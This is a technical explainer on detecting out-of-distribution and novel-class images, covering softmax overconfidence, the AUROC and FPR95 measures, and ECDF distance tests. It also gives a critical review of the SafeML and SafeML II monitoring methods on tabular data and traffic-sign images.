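# Detecting outliers and novel classes in image classifiers: why feature-distribution tests struggle with convolutional networks

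## What an image classifier does with an unfamiliar picture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Its designers choose the categories, collect pictures of each, and adjust the program until it labels those pictures correctly. They usually assume that later pictures will come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and say it fails when, for example, users upload selfies to a food classifier. An ordinary classifier labels a selfie as some dish instead of rejecting it, as a good system would.

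### From pixels to a class

An image classifier receives a colour picture as numbers. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high becomes 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Convolutional neural networks were long the standard way to turn these numbers into a class. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, date their dominance from roughly 2012 to 2020 and report that transformers, a different design, have since taken over. Research on unfamiliar images still relies heavily on convolutional networks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 classifiers that all use one convolutional design, ResNet-50, partly because it remains among the most widely used in research and practice.

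The basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights. In the Stanford lecture's example, a filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours and so has 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it moves the filter by one pixel and repeats. A 32 × 32 picture has 28 × 28 such positions, so each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of sums, and six filters produce six grids. Each grid is called an activation map, and its values are high wherever a patch of the picture resembles the filter's pattern.

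A filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of an image responds to it in any other. Sharing weights also saves memory. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest needs 34,944 parameters with sharing and about 105.7 million without, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of university course notes.

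After applying the filters, the network sets negative sums to zero, and at intervals a pooling layer shrinks the maps. Pooling commonly keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height and makes the result less sensitive to small movements of the object. Further filters work on the shrunken maps. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters often come to respond to oriented edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

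Near the end the network condenses its maps into a single vector, the penultimate-layer features. The final layer takes one weighted sum of these features for each class. The sums are the logits, raw scores that may be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A last function, softmax, converts them into probabilities. For class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

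### Why softmax has no "none of these"

Suppose a classifier has learned three traffic signs (stop, give way and no entry) and is given a picture of a tram warning, which was not in its training data. The network computes features and logits as it would for any picture. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0.5, softmax turns them into probabilities of 92.6% for stop, 4.6% for give way and 2.8% for no entry. These three probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "some other sign".

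Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If the logits had all been ten lower, at −6, −9 and −9.5, the evidence for every known sign would have been far weaker, but the output would still be 92.6% for stop. The percentage only compares the known signs with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them fits.

*TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024), a paper on monitoring classifiers, also mentions the unknown traffic sign and gives a starker example, in which a network trained on handwritten digits must answer with a digit even when the picture is of a person. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. They attributed much of this to the exponential in the formula, which turns a small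 lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Familiar digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the probability can help rank pictures by familiarity even though it is a poor measure of confidence.

The obvious fix is to add an "other" class, but that requires training pictures of everything that is not a stop, give-way or no-entry sign.

### Four things a monitor might have to catch

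A monitor is a component that runs beside the classifier and flags or rejects some of its answers. What it should flag is not entirely obvious, because at least four different events can count as something going wrong.

| Event | Example with traffic signs | Is the answer bound to be wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single outlier | One frame in which a sticker hides half of a stop sign | No |
| Novel class | A type of sign absent from the training labels | Yes |
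| Covariate shift | Dusk, fog or a new camera alters how the known signs look | No |
| Misclassification of a familiar image | A clear no-entry sign that the network labels "stop" | Yes, by definition |

The rows overlap. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines an outlier as a picture that differs markedly from the rest of a given collection, for any reason, so a single tram warning among a thousand stop signs is both an outlier and a member of a novel class. An outlier from a known class may still get the right label, as a half-hidden stop sign often will, and a single outlier barely changes an average. A picture from a novel class cannot get the right label, because the classifier has no label for that class.

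Covariate shift makes it hard to decide which pictures a monitor should flag. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured a convolutional network's accuracy. It fell from 93.7% on the unaltered pictures to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. But at factor 2 about four in five answers were still right, and the network labelled one of the example pictures, a cat, correctly at every level. A milder change could leave accuracy unchanged. A monitor that flags every brightened picture would therefore discard many correct answers, and no particular brightness marks the point at which it should start flagging.

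The fourth kind of event also occurred in this experiment. The network mislabelled about 6% of the unaltered pictures, including a frog that it labelled a ship. Anyone measuring the classifier's accuracy before using it would already have counted errors like these. The incoming data has not changed, so a test for changed data should not flag them.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many detection papers use, gives a more exact definition, in which one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region contains practically all of its probability and practically none of the other's. Its example is a picture of a car compared with a collection of animal pictures.

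Nobody can write down the training distribution for photographs, so benchmark makers count an image as OOD if its class was absent from training. Under that rule, a blurred dog is in-distribution for a dog classifier, because "dog" is still the right answer and Zhang and colleagues want the classifier to give it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on runway detection for landing aircraft, and in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* they also count shifts in weather, lighting and sensors as OOD, along with new content. The same foggy stop sign can therefore be in-distribution under one definition and OOD under the other. Guérin and colleagues doubt that a natural boundary exists. They cite a result that in high-dimensional data such as images, even ordinary test pictures almost never lie between the training pictures in the geometric sense,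 so only the training pictures themselves are unambiguously in the distribution.

The field names novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection don't help much, because all three fields look for unfamiliar classes. The survey by Yang and colleagues separates them mainly by whether the system must also classify the familiar images. It separates open-set recognition from OOD detection mainly by how researchers build the test. For open-set recognition they usually hold back some classes of one dataset, while for OOD detection they treat a whole dataset as familiar and take the unfamiliar images from other datasets.

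How foreign an image is matters a great deal. Near-OOD images closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images hardly resemble them at all. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also having an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, version 1.5 takes its near-OOD images from two other collections of everyday objects, after removing 1,203 pictures that showed CIFAR-10 classes. Its far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to sort by meaning, so they grouped the foreign datasets by how hard existing detectors found them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard to detect", so it is unsurprising that detectors do worse there.

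### One image or a batch

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score one picture at a time. They compute an OOD score S(x) for each picture x and flag the picture if S(x) reaches a threshold λ. The alternative is to collect a batch of new pictures and test whether the batch could have come from the training distribution. In SafeML, a monitoring approach built on such tests, this batch is called a buffer.

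These are different jobs, and success at one implies little about the other. Imagine a thousand pictures from a camera whose lens has slowly clouded. Each might pass on its own, and the drift shows only in the group. A batch can also look wrong although every picture in it is familiar, for instance if a car drives along a road where nearly all the signs are stop signs. The reverse happens when unfamiliar pictures are rare. Krumpl and colleagues describe the stream that a deployed classifier receives as a mixture,

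P_test = (1 − π) P_ID + π P_OOD,

where π is the unknown share of OOD images. If π is 1%, a batch of 100 holds one foreign picture on average, and the other 99 pull every statistic of the batch towards normal. Even when a batch test does raise an alarm, it does not pick out the picture responsible, and it has to wait until the batch is full, which is no use to a car that must react to the sign ahead.

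Research on image classifiers has mostly not addressed the batch problem. Yang and colleagues exclude group anomalies from their survey. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. They remark that this definition would suit detecting a gradual decline, but that most OOD papers study a different problem.

### Measuring a detector

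Nearly every comparison of single-image detectors uses the same two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen in-distribution image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC requires no threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better.

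Suppose a detector gives 20 familiar signs the OOD scores 1 to 20, and gives four unfamiliar signs scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The unfamiliar sign has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70 of the 80 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar sign, so the AUROC is 87.5%. To accept 95% of the familiar signs, or 19 of the 20, the threshold must be just above 19. Two of the four unfamiliar signs score below that, so the FPR95 is 50%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore accept half of the unfamiliar signs at a threshold that someone might use in practice.

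The two versions of OpenOOD define FPR95 differently. In the first, Yang and colleagues count the in-distribution images as the positives, which gives the measure just described. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues count the OOD images as the positives. Taken literally, this definition makes FPR95 the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones. In the example, the detector would have to catch all four foreign images, which requires a threshold of 12.5, and would wrongly flag eight of the 20 familiar signs, or 40%. The AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

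### A rival target: out of model scope

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should aim to reject the inputs that a model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer, and call everything else out of model scope. A foggy stop sign that the network labels correctly is then in scope, while a clear no-entry sign that it labels "stop" is out, as is any sign of a novel class. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the training data, and therefore the OOD status of any picture, stay the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. Under the newer definition, errors are the target and OOD detection is an imperfect proxy. In most of the novel-class experiments by Guérin and colleagues, even a perfect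 OOD detector would have missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The definition is exact where true labels are available, but they are not available in use, and "whatever the model gets wrong" gives a designer less to look for than "whatever differs from the training data". Dario and colleagues keep both kinds of monitor and add a third that checks the intended operating conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out of model scope" differently, applying it to an input when the network's internal representation of it lacks the features on which its predictions rely, even if the answer is right.

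## How feature-distribution tests work on tabular data

A feature-distribution test compares the values a feature takes in a batch of new data with the values it took in the training data. In a table, each row describes one case, such as a network connection, and each column holds one feature, such as how long the connection lasted. The test takes one column at a time and measures how much the distribution of the new values differs from that of the training values.

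### Five distances between two samples

The distances in this section all start from the empirical cumulative distribution function, or ECDF, which gives the share of a sample at or below each value. For a sample of n values,

F(x) = (number of values ≤ x) / n.

The ECDF is 0 below the smallest value, climbs in steps and reaches 1 at the largest value. Two large samples from the same distribution have nearly the same ECDF, so a wide gap between the curves suggests that the distribution has changed.

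There are several ways to turn that gap into one number. In the formulas below, F is the ECDF of the training values, G that of the new values, and H that of both samples pooled. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

It lies between 0 and 1, and depends only on the point where the gap is widest. The Kuiper distance adds up the largest gap in each direction:

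Kuiper = max (F(x) − G(x)) + max (G(x) − F(x)).

The Kuiper test helps when the values spread out without shifting overall. Suppose the training values are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the new ones are 1, 2, 6, 10 and 11. Both samples average 6. The new cumulative curve is up to 0.4 higher on the left and up to 0.4 lower on the right, so the KS statistic is 0.4 and the Kuiper statistic, which adds the two gaps, is 0.8.

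The Cramér-von Mises distance uses the gap at every observed value z in the pooled sample, and the Anderson-Darling distance adds a weight to each term. Rolke (2025), in *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data*, writes them as

CvM = Σ (F(z) − G(z))²

AD = Σ (F(z) − G(z))² / [H(z)(1 − H(z))],

leaving out the last point of the second sum, where the denominator is zero. The reason for the weight, as Dowd (2020), in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, explains, is that chance produces larger gaps in the middle of the data than at the ends. Dividing by H(1 − H) corrects for this and gives differences among the very small and very large values more influence.

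The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

Unlike the other four, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the values are as well as on their order. The documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, defines it as the smallest average distance that values must move to turn the first sample into the second.

### The calculation by hand

A feature such as the length of a connection in seconds might have five training values, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and five new values, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

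| Value x | F(x), training | G(x), new | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at x = 5, so the KS distance is 0.6. The Wasserstein distance is the total area of the gaps. Each gap is one second wide, so the area is the sum of the last column, 3.0 seconds. Pairing the sorted values gives the same answer. The pairs are 1 and 3, 2 and 6, 4 and 7, 5 and 9, and 8 and 10, and their differences add up to 15 seconds, an average of 3.0 seconds per pair.

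If the last new value were 100 instead of 10, the KS distance would still be 0.6, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 21 seconds. The Wasserstein distance also changes if the column is in milliseconds instead of seconds, so columns need a common scale before their Wasserstein distances are averaged.

To judge whether a KS distance of 0.6 is large, a test calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large. If both samples came from one distribution, any division of the ten values into two groups of five would be equally likely. Of the 252 such divisions, 90 give a KS distance of 0.6 or more, so the p-value is 0.36 and the data give no good reason to think that the distribution has changed. With a hundred values in each sample, a KS distance of about 0.2 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

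None of the five distances is best for every kind of change. Dowd simulated samples of 50 values and found that KS and Kuiper detected a shift in the mean less often than the other three. When only the spread changed, Kuiper and Wasserstein did better than the rest. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends KS as a general-purpose test for moderate samples and Anderson-Darling where shifts in rare events matter.

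### How SafeML uses the distances

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed using these distances to monitor a classifier while it runs, when nobody has the true labels. The method needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. The SafeML project documentation describes the workflow. Suppose, for example, that a classifier uses two columns, duration and packet size, to sort network connections into "normal" and "attack".

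1. The engineers train the classifier on trusted, labelled data and measure its accuracy.
2. They store an ECDF for each feature within each class. Two classes and two columns give four ECDFs.
3. In use, the monitor collects a batch of connections, say 200, and groups them by predicted label. Perhaps the classifier calls 170 normal and 30 attacks.
4. The monitor computes the ECDFs of each group and measures their distances from the stored ones. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, note that SafeML averages the distances over the features.
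5. It compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance.

The system keeps using the classifier's answers if the distance is small, and switches to a fallback or calls a human if it is large. For example, Aslansefat and colleagues describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to take over. While the batch is too small for a reliable distance, the monitor keeps collecting inputs. *Keep your Distance* (2022), a follow-up paper, also describes using resampling to compute a p-value, to check that a measured distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

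The third step matters for novel classes because rows from a new type of attack fall into either the "normal" or the "attack" group. If there are only a few of them among many familiar rows, they will barely change that group's ECDFs.

The 2020 paper does not specify a batch size or threshold. SafeML's *Frequently asked questions* leave both to the designer, who should check the choice against false alarms, missed shifts and the delay that a larger batch causes. Farhad and colleagues report batch-size estimates of 120 and 140 samples from two methods, but only for one synthetic driving dataset. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still lists tuning the threshold as a challenge.

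### From the Chernoff bound to the KS distance

A distance shows that the inputs have changed. Aslansefat and colleagues also want to use it to estimate the classifier's accuracy, and they base their argument on a classical result about overlapping classes.

Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes by a single measurement x. The best it can do at each x is to pick the more probable class, so its chance of error there is the smaller of the two probabilities:

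P(error | x) = min [P(1 | x), P(2 | x)].

The overall error is the average of this over all x, which is awkward to calculate. But for any non-negative a and b, and any λ between 0 and 1, min [a, b] ≤ a^λ b^(1−λ). Putting the right-hand side in place of the minimum gives the Chernoff bound,

P(error) ≤ P(1)^λ P(2)^(1−λ) ∫ p(x | 1)^λ p(x | 2)^(1−λ) dx,

where P(1) and P(2) are the shares of the two classes and p(x | 1) and p(x | 2) are the densities of x within them. If x is normally distributed in each class, the integral equals e^(−θ), where θ grows as the classes move apart. Aslansefat and colleagues set λ to ½, which makes θ the Bhattacharyya distance, and obtain

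P(correct) = 1 − √(P(1) P(2)) e^(−θ).

The argument is standard up to this point, but they then use the two distributions to represent the training data and the new data of a single class, rather than two classes that the classifier must tell apart. They say that comparing a class with itself should make P(error) one and P(correct) zero. But with equal shares their formula gives one half for both, and in any case a monitor should report high accuracy when nothing has changed.

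The step to the KS distance has a similar problem. For a single cut-off T, with class 2 mostly below it and class 1 mostly above it, they write the error as

P(error) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T)).

(With equal shares there should be a factor of ½ in front.) A larger gap between the curves means a smaller error, as it should when the classes are easier to separate. The next equation, however, is

P(error) ≈ max (F₂(x) − F₁(x)),

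in which a larger gap means a larger error. The paper offers no derivation for the change of sign. It makes sense if F₁ and F₂ now stand for old and new data that ought to match, and it is reasonable to expect more errors when they don't match. But that expectation is a hypothesis to test by experiment, because the Chernoff bound no longer supports it.

The KS distance measures how well a single cut-off can tell old data from new. With samples of equal size, the best cut-off classifies a value correctly with probability (1 + KS)/2. In the hand calculation, the rule "anything above 5 is new" sorts eight of the ten values correctly, which is 80%, or (1 + 0.6)/2. That figure does not measure how well anyone can tell attacks from normal traffic.

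The distance between two sets of inputs also doesn't depend on which classifier is running. If packet sizes double overnight, a classifier that looks only at duration is unaffected, while one that relies on packet size may fail badly. Accuracy can improve if the new values of each class lie further from the boundary between the classes. It can also collapse without any change in the inputs, which Dolin and colleagues call concept drift. They use separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. The second test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin, which requires true labels.

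Grouping by predicted label means that the classifier affects the calculation, but only indirectly, because a different classifier produces different groups. The experiments show the extent of this influence.

### Three datasets with two features

Aslansefat and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes. In the spiral data, the classes wind around each other, and in the circle data, their boundary is curved. In the XOR pattern, one class fills two opposite corners of a square and the other fills the remaining two. The researchers used 80% of each dataset for training and testing, with ten-fold cross-validation, and kept 20% for validation. The validation points came from the same dataset, so the experiment had no deliberate shift.

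They compared five classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) separates classes with a straight line, while the other four (a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a random forest) can follow more complicated boundaries. For each classifier, they estimated accuracy from KS, Kuiper, Anderson-Darling, Wasserstein and a mixture of Anderson-Darling and Wasserstein, then compared the estimates with the lowest accuracy across the ten folds. They prefer the minimum to the average because safety depends on the worst case.

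No straight line can separate the XOR classes, and LDA did little better than chance, with a minimum accuracy of 51% and an average of 59%. The estimates for LDA were 76% from Wasserstein, 77% from KS and Kuiper, 90% from Anderson-Darling and 99% from the mixture. The other four classifiers had minimum accuracies between 97% and 99.6%, and the estimates for them ranged from 91% to 99.7%.

The other two datasets show much the same pattern. The table gives the smallest and largest error among the five estimates, in percentage points.

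| Classifier | XOR | Spiral | Circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 24.7–47.7 | 8.8–52.9 | 25.0–49.8 |
| Decision tree | 0.0–6.5 | 3.1–15.9 | 1.9–24.3 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1.6–6.2 | 0.1–7.6 | 0.5–3.8 |
| Support vector machine | 1.4–6.2 | 0.1–7.6 | 0.2–4.4 |
| Random forest | 0.1–8.5 | 0.4–5.0 | 0.5–3.5 |

The close estimates are weak evidence for the method. On the XOR data, guessing 98% for every classifier would have come within 1.6 points for all four good ones, while the KS estimates missed by 4.4 to 6.6 points. A useful accuracy estimate also has to separate good classifiers from bad ones, and the XOR estimates for LDA were lower than for the others but still far too high. Aslansefat and colleagues say that overestimating a classifier's error is acceptable because it reduces performance but not safety. For LDA, the method underestimated the error, which is dangerous.

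Even if the derivation were sound, the Chernoff bound could not have prevented this, because it limits the error of the best possible classifier, and LDA is far from the best on XOR data. The Bhattacharyya distance estimate, which comes most directly from the bound, by contrast underestimated the accuracy of the four good classifiers on XOR. It put their accuracy at about 50%, roughly what the formula gives when the two distributions match.

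XOR also shows a weakness of testing each column separately. If the four corners contain equal numbers of points, both classes have the same distribution of values in each column. A classifier that swapped every label would always be wrong, but each group's column ECDFs would still match those the monitor had stored, so every distance would be close to zero.

### Network traffic

The larger test used CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated network traffic for research on intrusion detection. Monday's traffic is harmless, and the other weekdays include attacks. Aslansefat and colleagues focused on Wednesday, which has attacks meant to overwhelm a server with requests, and Thursday morning, which has password guessing and two kinds of attack on web pages. They used traditional classifiers such as naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. In each of 100 runs, they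 drew 70% of the data at random for training and testing and used the rest to estimate accuracy.

They present the results as box plots of the distances beside the measured accuracy. On Wednesday's data, they judged Kuiper and Wasserstein the best measures and Chernoff the worst. On Thursday's data, KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein performed best, though with rather high variation between runs. They conclude that KS is the most effective measure overall, which is hard to reconcile with Wednesday's ranking.

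The correlation coefficients in the 2020 paper relate the distances to the class labels, so they don't show that accuracy falls as distance grows. The labels are numbers that stand for types of traffic, and the coefficients would change if someone numbered the attacks in another order. Later papers, including *Keep your Distance* and the one by Farhad and colleagues, still cite the 2020 paper for a negative correlation between distance and accuracy.

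A smaller demonstration in the same paper is more convincing, though it tests a more modest claim. Aslansefat and colleagues took 1,500 samples of one class from Wednesday's data as a reference and slid a window of the same size along the recording. The window's average distance from the reference rose and fell as the type of traffic changed. One attack class barely changed it, and another had too few samples to register, which they suggest a shorter window could fix. The distances therefore detected changes in traffic fairly well, though that is different from estimating accuracy.

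Other researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and regression, and a follow-up, SafeML II, applied it to images. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. SafeML's users still have to decide what a small distance means in their case. According to SafeML's FAQ, the method does not prove that a classifier is correct, robust or safe.

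### When the tests work

Feature-distribution tests suit tables like the network data partly because such tables can have few columns. The tests average the distances across columns, so a large shift in one column raises the average less when there are many others. Suppose one column has a KS distance of 0.6 while every other column has a background value of 0.05. The average is 0.33 with two columns but only 0.06 with 50, where a threshold set to ignore the background will probably miss the shift. With few columns, an engineer can also inspect each distance separately.

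An alternative to averaging is to compare all the columns jointly, but a joint ECDF over many columns is hard to estimate. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) gives this as the reason the KS, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests are popular for single columns but much less so for several together. It also points out that estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge more slowly as columns are added.

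A column in a table also has the same meaning in every row. If a column holds packet sizes, two ECDFs of it describe the same quantity at different times. When the distance between them grows, the engineer knows which quantity has changed and can look for a cause, such as a software update or a faulty sensor. If the column held packet sizes in some rows and durations in others, the engineer could still compute the distance, but the comparison would be worthless.

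Large samples help because a gap that is unremarkable among five values, as in the hand calculation, is strong evidence among hundreds. The relevant sample size is the number of rows in each predicted class, which may be only a few per batch for a rare class. The rows should also be roughly independent, as Dolin and colleagues assume within each period they compare. Network traffic can easily violate this assumption, because a single attack may send a thousand nearly identical connections, which carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

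Finally, the shift has to be visible in at least one column. Rolke's simplest counterexample uses two normally distributed columns that are unrelated in one dataset and correlated in the other. Each column looks the same in both datasets, so no single-column test can detect the difference, however large the sample. Tests that compare whole rows can detect it. In Rolke's simulations on continuous data with two or five columns, a test based on distances between rows detected 82.6% of the differences on average, against 53.8% for a KS test on the joint ECDF. He still expects most real differences to appear in at least one column, because datasets whose columns all match can differ only in rather special ways. He adds that the problem becomes harder as the number of columns grows.

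## What is lost when an image is flattened into pixels

A feature-distribution test on photographs requires a choice of features. The simplest is to use the pixels, so that photographs of the same size form a table with one row per photograph and one column for each pixel and colour. In 2021, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues used this pixel-wise flattening to extend SafeML to images, as SafeML II, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They write that the first version could not work with images, particularly when the classifier was a convolutional network. They add that it could lead to wrong decisions because it did not check whether a distance might be due to chance.

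### How SafeML II compares traffic signs

The researchers tried SafeML II on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of 43 types of sign. They trained a network with three convolutional layers, which labelled 98.0% of the test images correctly. SafeML II requires engineers to check the classifier's accuracy before monitoring begins. If the accuracy is too low (the researchers mention 95% as a possible minimum), the engineers must find a better classifier or better data. The first version had no such check, and it badly overestimated the accuracy of a straight-line classifier on the XOR data. That classifier would have failed the check.

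The rest of the procedure follows the original SafeML, with pixels in place of columns. The engineers split each 30 × 30 training image into its red, green and blue values and write each colour as a vector of 900 numbers. Each class therefore needs 2,700 ECDFs, one for every position in the three vectors. Each ECDF for the 60 km/h class summarises 1,410 values, one from each training image. The batch in the experiment has 15 images. The monitor calculates a p-value for each distance and keeps only the distances with p-values below 0.05 before comparing them with the threshold.

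The p-value comes from a bootstrap, a form of resampling. A common method pools the old and new values, draws two random samples of the original sizes from the pool, and measures the distance between them. Aslansefat and colleagues resample 1,000 times. Under this method, a pixel's distance counts if fewer than 50 of the 1,000 random distances are at least as large as the observed one. With 2,700 comparisons per class, some pixels will pass by chance.

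The average depends on how the monitor treats pixels whose KS distance is not significant. If it counts their distance as zero, an unchanged batch gets a low average. If it leaves them out, only large distances remain. With 15 new values, a KS distance must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the average could never be lower than that, even for a batch of ordinary signs. The paper states only that the monitor drops these distances from its list.

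As in the original SafeML, the driver takes over when the result is far from the threshold. When it misses the threshold by about 5%, the monitor collects more images, or the car uses GPS, stored maps or nearby vehicles. At one point the paper states the rule backwards, accepting the network's answer if the distance is higher than the threshold. *Keep your Distance*, which Aslansefat co-wrote, gives the sensible version, in which the system accepts the network's answer when the distance is low.

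### The 60 km/h signs

The most detailed example is the 60 km/h speed limit sign, which has 450 images in the test set. The network labelled 435 of them (96.7%) correctly and mistook the other 15 for different signs. A map for each colour shows the Wasserstein distance at each pixel between the misread signs and training images.

The distances were largest in the middle of the image in all three colours, and smaller in blue than in red or green. The maps also showed differences in the background around the sign, but these disappeared with the p-value check. The researchers show one of the misread signs and say a person could probably read it by looking carefully, which is their reason for asking the driver.

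They then estimated the network's accuracy on five classes they considered safety-critical. The estimate from the Wasserstein distance was closest to the true accuracy for three of them. For the crossroads warning, the Anderson-Darling estimate was closer, and for the give-way sign, the closest figure was the lower end of a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. They report that the Wasserstein distance tracked changes in the true accuracy only when they included the p-value check.

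Coming closer to the true accuracy than the Wilson lower limit isn't very impressive, because a lower limit is supposed to be too low. With the multiplier the researchers chose, 435 right answers out of 450 give a limit of 92.6%, four points below the true figure. They also don't describe how they convert distance to accuracy. A Wasserstein distance has no upper limit, as they point out, so turning it into a percentage requires some rule. They do say that the distances always correlated with accuracy in their experiments.

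### Fifteen images that a monitor could not have grouped

The bigger problem is that the experiment used information a running monitor would not have. The researchers could group the 15 misread signs only because they knew that all of them were 60 km/h signs, which the network had labelled as something else. In use, the monitor has no true labels and must rely on the network's, as Aslansefat and colleagues explained when they introduced SafeML. It might put one misread sign with the 80s, another with the 50s and a third with the end-of-limit signs. Its "60" group would contain only signs the network had labelled 60, including any it had labelled wrongly.

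The maps show where misread 60 km/h signs differ from the training images of their class, but not that the monitor would have flagged those signs in traffic.

The paper describes no comparison with a batch of 15 correctly classified images of 60 km/h signs, which would have been useful. Such a batch might well have looked unusual too, because the photographs are not independent. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the collection, explains that the training images come in tracks of 30, each showing one physical sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who compiled the data, report in *Man vs. Computer* that they kept all the images of a sign in the same part of the collection. The 450 test images must then show only 15 different signs, and the 15 errors could all come from one or two of them. A branch hiding part of one sign could explain both the errors and the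 differences on the map.

### A stroke that moves by one pixel

Reducing each pixel to a separate ECDF discards the information about which pixels were neighbours. Flattening alone loses nothing, because anyone who knows that each row has 30 pixels can fold the vector back into a picture. The network in this experiment also flattens its own activation maps before its last layers. With separate ECDFs, shuffling the 900 positions into the same random order in every image would turn the signs into speckle but leave the average distance exactly the same.

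When images are flattened into pixels, a small shift in position can produce a larger average KS distance than a new symbol does. Suppose every training image is a white 5 × 5 grid with a black vertical stroke down the middle column, and every new image shows the same stroke one pixel further to the right. Ten of the 25 pixels switch between black and white. Each of the ten has a KS distance of 1, and the average over the image is 0.4. If the new images instead show a horizontal stroke through the centre, a symbol absent from the training images, only eight pixels change and the average is 0.32.

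| New images | Pixels that change | Average KS distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same vertical stroke | 0 of 25 | 0 |
| The vertical stroke, one pixel to the right | 10 of 25 | 0.40 |
| A horizontal stroke (novel class) | 8 of 25 | 0.32 |

The familiar symbol gets a larger distance than the novel one. No threshold can accept the shifted stroke and flag the horizontal one.

A column in a table means the same thing in every row, but a given pixel may hold part of a digit in one photograph, the white beside the digit in the next, and the red rim in a third. Farhad and colleagues, who include Aslansefat, later wrote that individual pixels are not representative features of an image and can lead to poor results.

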